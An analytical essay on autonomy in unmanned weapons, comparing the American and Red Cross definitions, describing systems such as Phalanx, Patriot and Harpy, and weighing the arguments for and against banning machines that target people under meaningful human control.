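# Autonomy in unmanned weapons and human control over lethal decisions

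## What makes an unmanned weapon autonomous

An unmanned weapon is an armed aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or munition with no person aboard. Some are drones whose pilot steers them and fires their weapons over a data link, perhaps from another continent. Others, called autonomous weapon systems, select and strike a target after launch without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed these systems in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The latest CCW review conference ran from 16 to 20 November 2026.

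The dispute is about when a person must decide whether to use force. Many of the governments and campaign groups that want a new treaty would ban machines from targeting people. The United States requires human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. India presents drones as a complement to crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, and wants people to keep the power to approve or stop a strike.

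The word "unmanned" conflates whether anyone is aboard with who or what decides to fire. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, has no one aboard, but a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground choose the target and release the missile. A destroyer has about three hundred people aboard, yet a gun on its deck can open fire on an incoming missile without any of them pulling a trigger. Whether anyone is aboard is therefore no evidence of whether a weapon is autonomous or under human control. Saying that a machine "decides" to fire is shorthand for software comparing sensor readings with a stored description and releasing the weapon when the two match.

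### The steps of a strike

The "kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from looking for a target to checking the damage. Armed forces divide it differently, but seven steps are enough to locate the point at which a weapon becomes autonomous. The steps are to find something in the search area, identify what it is, track its position, select it from everything in view as the object to strike, approve that particular strike, engage the target by firing at it or diving into it, and assess what the strike hit.

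| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with automated navigation | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, watching video | Operator, while software flies the search pattern | Sensors and software |
| Identify | Operator | Operator | Software, using a stored target description |
| Track | Operator, steering the camera | Operator, while software holds the drone's course | Software |
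| Select | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Approve | Operator or commander | Operator or commander | Nobody approves the strike; a commander approved the launch |
| Engage | Operator fires | Operator fires | Software fires or starts the dive |
| Assess | Operator | Operator | People, if another sensor can see the site |

Whether an unmanned weapon is autonomous depends on how it performs its critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and not on how it flies, navigates or refuels. Automated navigation tends to mislead people because a drone that takes off, follows waypoints, avoids a hill and lands by itself looks much more like a robot than one flown by joystick, even though the person's role in the strike is the same in both.

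Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". A Just Security essay on weapons already in service pointed out that people use it for three ideas: the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task the machine performs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested asking of each task whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it with nobody able to intervene (CNAS 2015). The machine's intelligence is a separate question, because a machine can be designed to wait for approval or to strike without it, whether it is crude or very capable.

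### In, on and out of the loop

The command relationship is usually described in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in a strike. Suppose an enemy vehicle carrying an air-defence radar has parked at the edge of a town, and a loitering munition is overhead. This is an explosive drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on it.

With a human in the loop, the munition's receiver detects the radar, software labels the signal, and the operator gets a picture, a position and a request to approve the strike. The munition keeps circling until the operator approves, so it does not strike if the operator is too busy to answer. If the picture shows a clinic next to the vehicle, the operator can refuse or wait for the vehicle to move.

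With a human on the loop, the detection is the same, but the software selects the vehicle and begins the attack itself. The operator watches a display and has some number of seconds to abort. The clinic is safe only if the operator notices it in time. In practice, the difference is that the strike goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, whereas with a human in the loop it would not.

With a human out of the loop, the commander's part ends at launch. Before launch, the commander sets a search area, a band of radar frequencies and perhaps a time limit. After launch, nobody is asked to approve the attack or is able to abort it. The munition dives on whatever transmits in that band within that area, which may be the vehicle at the edge of the town or a second vehicle of the same model that nobody knew about. The commander exercises judgement about an area and a class of object, but nobody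 assesses the individual vehicle before the munition attacks it.

An ordinary homing missile complicates this scheme. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on such weapons, described one to Schneider. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile. After some distance, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, all without human supervision. Horowitz added that the radar might be on top of a school. A person was "in the loop" because they approved the strike, but nobody could stop the missile during its flight. The phrase refers only to approval, which is a different safeguard from the power to call off an attack.

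The three phrases also have no legal standing. No treaty defines them, and the American directive on autonomy in weapons does not use them. Writers apply them to official categories afterwards, and they fit only loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy and treats supervised, on-the-loop weapons as a contrasting class, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A ship's gun supervised by a sailor who can override it is therefore autonomous under the directive but falls outside the primer's category of full autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* presents the phrases as only a rough match for the official categories.

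The same weapon can also operate under different forms of human control. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly run the entire mission by themselves. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Both descriptions apply to the same hardware, so a legal category based on loop terms would have to depend on a setting and a procedure, both of which a commander can change quickly.

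### The American and Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition dropped "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the wording of the 2012 edition. The deletion seems to make no difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

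The directive contrasts this with the semi-autonomous weapon, "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software in such a weapon may still find, identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). Selection is the only one of the seven steps that a person must perform. Horowitz's radar missile is semi-autonomous by this test if tactics and procedure make it likely that the only radar within the seeker's view is the one the pilot chose.

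Much then depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it excludes a general class or a particular model of tank. Just Security tested the wording on a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now search for the individual tanks. If they do, software is picking out single vehicles and attributing them to a group that no longer exists, which looks very much like autonomous selection.

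The directive also defines one category by capability ("can select and engage") and the other by purpose ("intended to only engage"), so a drone that can select targets but whose owner intends it to fire only on an operator's command appears to satisfy both definitions. A revision might remove this overlap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's head, under the department's new secondary name) 90 days to update the directive. That period ended by the end of September, and no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

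In a May 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, defined autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". According to the paper, after a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

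The two definitions share a core idea, and both cover supervised weapons. The American directive has a semi-autonomous class that can include a missile that locks on to a target after launch. The ICRC has no such class, so under its definition, whether such a missile counts as autonomous depends on how much the user knew about what the seeker would encounter. The directive excludes mines, while the ICRC has described them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, which fits its definition because a mine applies force to whatever sets off its sensor. The directive sorts weapons by what an operator has selected, to decide which of them need extra approval inside the Pentagon. The ICRC focuses on what the user does not know at the moment of the strike, which is the root of its legal and ethical concern.

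### Autonomous engagement before machine learning

By either definition, autonomous weapons entered service more than forty years ago. The US Navy's Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars, and it is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its computer measures the speed and course of each object on the radar and works out whether it threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire when an object's track meets preset criteria. Horowitz told Schneider that an operator can switch the algorithm on when too many missiles are coming in at once, and that around forty militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

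The Patriot, which the US Army also fielded in the 1980s, does similar work over a much larger area. A ground radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and a computer classifies them by factors such as speed, height, course and response to an electronic identification signal. The crew can decide each launch themselves or put the system in automatic mode, in which the software launches interceptors unless the crew orders it to hold fire.

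Both are defensive and normally have a person supervising them, whereas the Israeli Harpy is neither defensive nor supervised. It is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars, in service since the early 1990s, and it works much like the out-of-the-loop case above. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says it circles for up to nine hours and attacks radar emitters without human supervision, but only within a holding area and frequency range that an operator chose beforehand. Unlike the pilot's missile, Harpy can be launched without anyone knowing of a particular radar. It therefore fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because "any emitter in this band" is a class of target, which does not count as a specific group under the directive.

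None of this required AI in the sense that most people now use the word. Horowitz calls the software in the older systems "good old-fashioned AI", the field's term for hand-written rules, and stresses that it is essentially deterministic, so the same inputs give the same result. Harpy does not learn either. CEPA therefore regards its behaviour as predictable, but grants that it could still cause collateral damage. Someone who knows exactly what rule a weapon follows may still not know what the weapon will encounter on the ground.

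*Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (E-International Relations, 2021) gives two reasons why so few people objected to systems such as Phalanx and Patriot: they operate within strict parameters that they cannot change, and shooting at incoming ordnance raises few legal or ethical problems. The second reason holds for Phalanx in its usual role, but less so for Patriot, which also fires at crewed aircraft. Newer weapons remove more of these limits. For example, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), drones that used AI to identify their targets killed soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine.

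### Autonomy as a matter of degree

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* of October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also advised the Pentagon on this policy, argue from this history that autonomy is a matter of degree. It is the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and it depends on how people choose to use the weapon as much as on the technology. They therefore think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, although everyone wants a yes-or-no property that can be read off the machine. Two people can both say "autonomous weapon" while one pictures a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS and the other a machine that decides by itself whom to kill and when. Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the early 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to such a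 mismatch over the phrase "fully autonomous weapons".

This seems correct as a description, and an organisation with very different policy aims supports it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a 2019 ICRC report that found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". Harpy, an existing weapon, illustrates the point. It has almost no discretion when set to search for ten minutes over a strip of desert where intelligence has just located a radar battery, but a great deal when set to search for nine hours over a populated coast. The airframe and software are the same in both cases, and both definitions classify the two missions the same way.

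Treating autonomy as a continuum, however, makes a prohibition harder to write. A prohibition has to define what it prohibits, and "too autonomous" is too vague, because any government whose weapon lies near the middle of the range can claim that it is permitted. The Pentagon itself draws a line in Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon's classification as autonomous or semi-autonomous helps determine whether senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. Without a threshold, weapons could also become more autonomous through small steps that each look harmless next to the one before, with no clear point at which to object.

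Verification is also harder if autonomy lies partly in the choices of the people using a weapon, because an inspector cannot establish it by taking the weapon apart. For example, examining the design of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, would not settle the dispute over how it was used in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use there against logistics convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and, according to Just Security, maintains that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

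A rule-maker could still draw a line. Legislatures set a blood-alcohol limit even though drunkenness is a matter of degree, knowing that the exact figure is a choice. Weapons are harder because discretion has several components (how large an area, how long a search, how broad a class of target, how many civilians nearby) and no single figure captures them. A rule-maker can limit each component separately or draw the line at one step, target selection, as the American and Red Cross definitions both broadly do. Horowitz and Kahn have shown that such a line will always put some quite similar weapons on opposite sides. Advocates of a treaty ought to admit this drawback, though most legal categories share it.

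### Weapons and decision-support systems

Horowitz and Kahn insist that decision-support systems differ in kind from autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people and does not itself fire. They place it in the targeting process, after the decision to start an operation and before the use of any particular weapon. People decide whether to act on a recommendation and, if they do, pass the target to operators, whose weapon may have some autonomy or none. Their example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. A rule about autonomous weapons would not cover such software, however much it influenced who was killed.

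The seven steps show why the distinction is sound and where it is weak. With a decision-support system, a person still approves the strike and fires the weapon, which is a real difference from Harpy. But the software may have found the target, identified it and put it at the top of a list, so even a strike by a remotely piloted drone, the most human-controlled case in the table, can begin with a choice made largely by a machine. Just Security expects autonomy to spread through networks of connected platforms, so the individual weapon may no longer be the main place to look for it. The characterization that the Geneva expert group adopted in September 2026 covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components", but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how much of such a network this includes.

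The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to all of these arrangements and places duties on the people and states that plan, order and carry out attacks. The rule of distinction requires them to target only military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

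## The case for banning machines that target people

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, who can perform them only while they still have a decision to make. With an autonomous weapon, people make their last decision when they activate it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon, though it concedes that views differ. Whoever activates the weapon must then judge in advance every strike it could make, anywhere and at any time it is active, whatever triggers it. A commander can do this for a gun that guards a ship in open water, but nobody can do it for a munition that spends an afternoon searching a town. The ICRC proposes limits meant to keep the possible strikes few enough for a person to judge, and a ban on weapons for which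 no limit would be enough.

The ICRC has asked for binding rules since 2021. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, joined it in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* of 2023. In August 2026 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed the appeal in a text that the ICRC published, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also want to prohibit machines that target people. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the joint appeal stops short of a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, so systems such as Phalanx could stay in service.

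### What the scheme would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all the others.

A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its user cannot understand, predict and explain what it will do. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. Its main examples are weapons with machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation, and some swarms, whose drones react to one another in ways that a designer can forecast only as a set of probabilities. The prohibition would also cover a weapon that is predictable on the test range but not where a commander wants to use it. This part of the scheme is imprecise. Most modern image recognition relies on machine learning, but a network that engineers froze before launch does not change in flight, even if nobody can fully explain its outputs.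 The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects but does not specify how much testing would provide it.

The case for prohibiting machines that target people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or is disabled by a wound. Whether a civilian counts as taking a direct part in the fighting can depend on intent. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection from attack, but if he steals them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him during the theft. A sensor would register much the same movements in both cases.

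The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which weapons of this kind would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A critic can think of exceptions, such as a fenced strip between two armies that no civilian ever enters. The ICRC answers with the history of landmines, which its definition covers. States first agreed on restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine may stay live. A year later, most of them concluded that such precautions were not enough for mines that a person sets off and banned those altogether, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful.

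For weapons that are predictable and attack only objects, the ICRC would limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of the mission (scale being mainly the number of strikes). It would allow their use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person must also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must have a mechanism that destroys or disarms it. The American and ICRC definitions of autonomy treat two missions of Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, alike, but these limits distinguish between them.

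| Limit | Ten-minute search over empty desert | Nine-hour search over a populated coast |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Air-defence radar, military by nature | The same |
| Duration | Short, so little can change | Long enough for the situation to change completely |
| Area | One strip where intelligence has located a radar | Many places the commander knows little about |
| Scale | One munition, one strike | The same |
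| Situation | No civilians | Civilians throughout the area |
| Supervision | None, so it needs a way to disarm or destroy itself | The same |

The desert mission could satisfy the scheme. The presence of civilians is enough to rule out the coastal mission, and its length and area count further against it. The scheme limits each component of a weapon's discretion separately. But the ICRC gives no figures for duration or area, so negotiators would still have to set them or leave the choice to commanders.

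All of these restrictions have precedents. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their user loses control of them. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty permits a weapon with submunitions only if it has fewer than ten, each able to detect and engage a single object and to disarm itself. The ICRC also argues that its limits largely follow current practice, in which armed forces use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. The restrictions are meant to stop forces from relaxing that practice, and if the ICRC is right, they would require little change today.

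### The two clauses and the bus

The draft before the Geneva expert group at the end of August 2026 contained neither a prohibition on targeting people nor a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. That limit was still in the chair's text in December 2025 but was later removed. The ICRC asked states to add both in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

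Its proposed paragraph 35 bis would prohibit the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". These words closely follow the 1997 definition of an anti-personnel mine. Since a drone with a camera does not work like a mine, the clause also covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A munition that searches for the outline of a tank would remain lawful under this clause, even with people inside the tank, because the profile describes the vehicle.

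The other proposal, paragraph 36(b) bis, would restrict the use of these weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank or a military radar qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while soldiers are living in it.

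To show why the difference matters, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Suppose an army requisitions the bus at eight in the morning. At nine, while soldiers are aboard, an enemy commander launches a munition set to attack buses of that model on the road to the front for the next two hours. The commander has correctly judged the bus to be a lawful target because it is carrying soldiers. At half past nine the soldiers get off. At ten the driver is returning along the same road with villagers aboard when the munition finds the bus. Its shape, heat and speed are the same as before, so it still fits the target profile and the munition attacks it.

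The bus was correctly identified at nine and the sensors worked at ten, but the soldiers had left before the strike. A pilot watching by video might have made the same mistake, but could have seen the soldiers leave and would then have had a duty to call off the attack. A tank would still have been a military target at ten. A separate problem is that military and civilian vehicles can look alike. The ICRC gives the example of a munition that searches for utility trucks taken over by soldiers, but may find trucks of the same shape full of fleeing civilians.

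The clause has a military disadvantage that its supporters should acknowledge. Armies move many soldiers and supplies in ordinary vans and pickups, and autonomous weapons could not attack those vehicles under this rule, even when they were lawful targets. An army that expected attacks by autonomous weapons would have a reason to put more troops in civilian vehicles. This would give them only limited protection, because an enemy could still strike the vehicles with a remotely piloted drone.

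The groups that want these prohibitions differ on when to insist on them. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Geneva meeting on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said that the prohibitions should extend to systems that target people but that such changes could wait for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also leaves the point to negotiations, while insisting that states must prohibit anti-personnel systems. The coalition also fears that delegates may lose sight of the broader importance of meaningful human control as they concentrate on compliance with existing law.

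### The theory of meaningful human control

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that it first appeared in the organisation's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The phrase caught on quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* describes an early Geneva meeting at which Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks.

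*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the idea from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The second premise explains the word "meaningful", and by that standard some weapons that have a human in the loop are also unacceptable. Article 36 lists the paper's requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action and the potential to intervene in time; and accountability. Control in this sense covers a weapon's design, its use and the period afterwards.

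These requirements leave much open, such as how much information is enough. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. The complaint is fair, although Article 36 (2016) said it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate, which is a more modest aim than writing a legal test.

Two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), made the most developed attempt at a test for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is really their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go out and help an injured neighbour and still be unable to leave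 the house, because the fear has made that person's decisions unresponsive to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and ask whether that whole process responds to reasons and is really the commander's own.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must get the right answer in the cases that arise, and it must be one that would still have done so if the facts had been different. A sensor system designed to detect children near a target tracks their presence if, across a wide range of conditions, it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. The philosophers illustrate failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do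 so perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The condition is modeled on the drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but think the weapon more capable than it is because they lack training. The system is then outside meaningful human control, because no single person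 has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

This account is stricter in one way than a rule that a person must press a button, and more permissive in another. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban, holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree because, in their view, people can exercise control through machines and across time. They think the weapons of their day would have failed the tracking condition on an open battlefield, but a highly autonomous weapon could meet it in future if armies used it only for suitable operations. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage may have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons and it is easy to assign blame. The account does not settle the moral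 question of whose reasons should count.

Meaningful human control therefore does not by itself justify a ban on targeting people. It supports limits on area, time and target, and it rules out weapons that nobody understands. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that armed forces are already shaping what counts as sufficient control through how they design and use air-defence systems and loitering munitions, often with operators who have only seconds to react. This gives states a reason to write down a standard soon, before that practice sets it for them. But people who would object even to a weapon that tracked every relevant reason, under a commander ready to take the blame, need a different argument for a ban.

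### The dignity argument

One argument for a ban appeals to human dignity. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* associates it with Asaro, who argued in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that a decision to kill is arbitrary unless a human being makes it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He said that machines should not hold power over human life and death because they have no morality and cannot die.

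1. Every person has a worth that others must take into account before killing them, and this includes an enemy soldier whom the law allows them to kill.
2. To take it into account, someone who understands what a death is must consider the reasons for and against this killing and be able to hold back.
3. Software that compares sensor readings with a target profile understands nothing about death and has no capacity for mercy. It registers an instance of a pattern.
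4. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, no human does the considering either, because the commander chose an area and a class of target without knowing who would be there.
5. The weapon's victims therefore die without anyone having considered whether to kill them, and this wrongs them even if the strike was accurate and lawful.

An example from George Orwell's *Looking Back on the Spanish War* makes step 2 easier to accept. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and no rule of war required Orwell to hold back. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but wrote that he did not shoot partly because of the trousers. It is hard to see how anyone could have written that reason into a target profile.

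If Heyns's argument works, better engineering cannot defeat it, though it might answer objections based on machines' errors or on the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a similar view to the Holy See, that it is wrong to let a machine control the life and death of a human being, however advanced the machine becomes.

The usual objection to the dignity argument is that war has never met its standard for how people are killed. Bomber crews flying too high to be seen from the ground kill people they never looked at, and artillery crews fire at map coordinates. It is difficult to say what dignity these victims had that the victim of an autonomous drone would lack, and the drone might spare people nearby.

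Defenders of the argument reply that it concerns what the attackers did beforehand, not how the victim experiences death. Someone chose where and when to drop the bomb, based on some information about who was there. Other people can ask for the reasons, and the crew may still be able to turn back. The law already forbids attackers to skip all this and bomb a town as if it were a single target. On this view, a bomb the victim never sees is acceptable only to the extent that someone considered the people it might kill, and a weapon that finds its own victims leaves no point at which anyone would do so.

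I think the reply answers the objection as it stands, but it weakens the argument. An artillery officer shelling a trench doesn't know the soldiers in it as individuals, so "considering this killing" must mean something weaker than step 2 suggests. Perhaps it means judging that the people in this place, now, may be killed. A commander who sends a munition to search the same trench for the next two minutes can make that judgement just as well. Step 4 is then false for very short and narrow missions, and becomes more plausible as the search gets longer and wider. The argument also fits poorly with the ICRC's clauses, which allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank and kill a crew whom nobody considered individually. One can answer that the weapon attacks the tank and not the crew as people, though that distinction may matter less to the crew.

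Dignity is a strong reason to oppose machines that hunt for people over hours and kilometres. To justify banning every weapon that a person's presence can trigger, supporters also need the legal argument about surrender and changing status, and the practical advantage of a simple rule. The ICRC cites both the risk of legal violations and the ethical unacceptability of such weapons.

### Who else would get the weapons

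Supporters also cite the risk of proliferation. The ICRC warns in its working paper that if armies develop weapons that recognise and attack people, other states and armed groups may acquire or modify them and use them for crimes, including terrorism. Police forces may want them too. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be incompatible with that rule. A weapon that attacks people matching a description would also be much more useful to a death squad than one that attacks radars, because it does not need a large number of men willing to do the killing.

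Much of the technology is civilian, which makes its spread hard to prevent. Consumer drones can already follow a person automatically, and software that finds human figures in video is freely available. A treaty would not take either off the market, and armed groups would not sign it. It could still keep governments from funding the harder parts, such as reliable recognition of camouflaged people or coordinated swarms, and from making and exporting the weapons by the thousand. The risk of proliferation is therefore a reason for states not to mass-produce these weapons, but a ban would not guarantee that nobody else has them.

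The ICRC points out that some of the most successful bans came before anyone had fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. It wants states to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons while current practice is still to use autonomous weapons against objects. That practice may already be changing. Stop Killer Robots writes that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, as the reports from Bakhmut also suggest. If those reports are right, the closer precedent is the 1997 landmine ban, which came after decades of use. A vast decrease in victims followed, but major military powers never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, have since left.

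### Could anyone verify a ban?

Opponents of a treaty often say that nobody could check whether states were obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles and visit chemical plants, but human control over a drone can depend on its settings, and the same camera can be used to find tanks or people, depending on the software. A government could pass an inspection and load different software afterward. The remains of a strike would not show whether an operator had approved it.

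All of this seems true, and it rules out the kind of assurance that arms-control inspections can give, but a prohibition could still be useful. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and neither do most of the rules on how armies fight. When such rules work, it is because military lawyers refuse to clear a weapon, companies refuse to build it, officers expect to answer for an order, and allies object. The Geneva draft would also require autonomous weapons to be traceable, so an investigator with access to the records might establish who approved what. A government that had cheated would probably not hand over those records, but a defector or a captured weapon might supply some.

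A ban could still leave states that obey it at a disadvantage against those that cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret programme for years. A state that gave up blinding lasers probably had little to lose if its enemy cheated, but one that gave up autonomous drones that target people could lose a great deal, above all where jamming cuts the operator's link. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers were reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries did. Supporters can reply that an army facing a cheat would still have remotely piloted drones, artillery and autonomous defences against incoming weapons, all of which their scheme permits. Whether that would be enough depends on how much military advantage there is in letting a machine choose which people to attack.

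## The case for human judgement without approval of each strike

The governments that oppose a ban mostly accept that people must be responsible for every use of force, but deny that someone must therefore approve every strike. In their view, a commander can judge a set of possible engagements in advance and remain responsible for all of them. A warship's captain does this when she switches a Phalanx gun to automatic mode.

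The United States has developed this position in the most detail. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, identifies three arguments that American delegates repeat in Geneva. The first is that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinguishing soldiers from civilians, weighing the expected harm and taking precautions. The second is that fixed standards of control would handicap American forces against enemies who ignored them. The third is that commanders, operators and the officials who design or approve a weapon remain accountable. American officials also claim that automated targeting could reduce civilian deaths.

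The case for judging strikes in advance is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. The law of war does not specify how long before impact people must carry out their legal duties. An artillery officer who orders a ten-minute barrage does not approve each shell. The ICRC accepts judgement in advance, provided the possible strikes are few enough for a person to assess. The disagreement is therefore about whether states should adopt written rules on how long a weapon may search, over how wide an area and for what targets. The United States would leave those decisions to commanders and a Pentagon review process.

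### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American paper that calls the word flexible and says the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends a Harpy to search a particular coast for radar signals in a particular band has made all four decisions without knowing which radar it will hit.

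The rest of the directive makes the phrase somewhat more specific. The U.S. Department of Defense must test these weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

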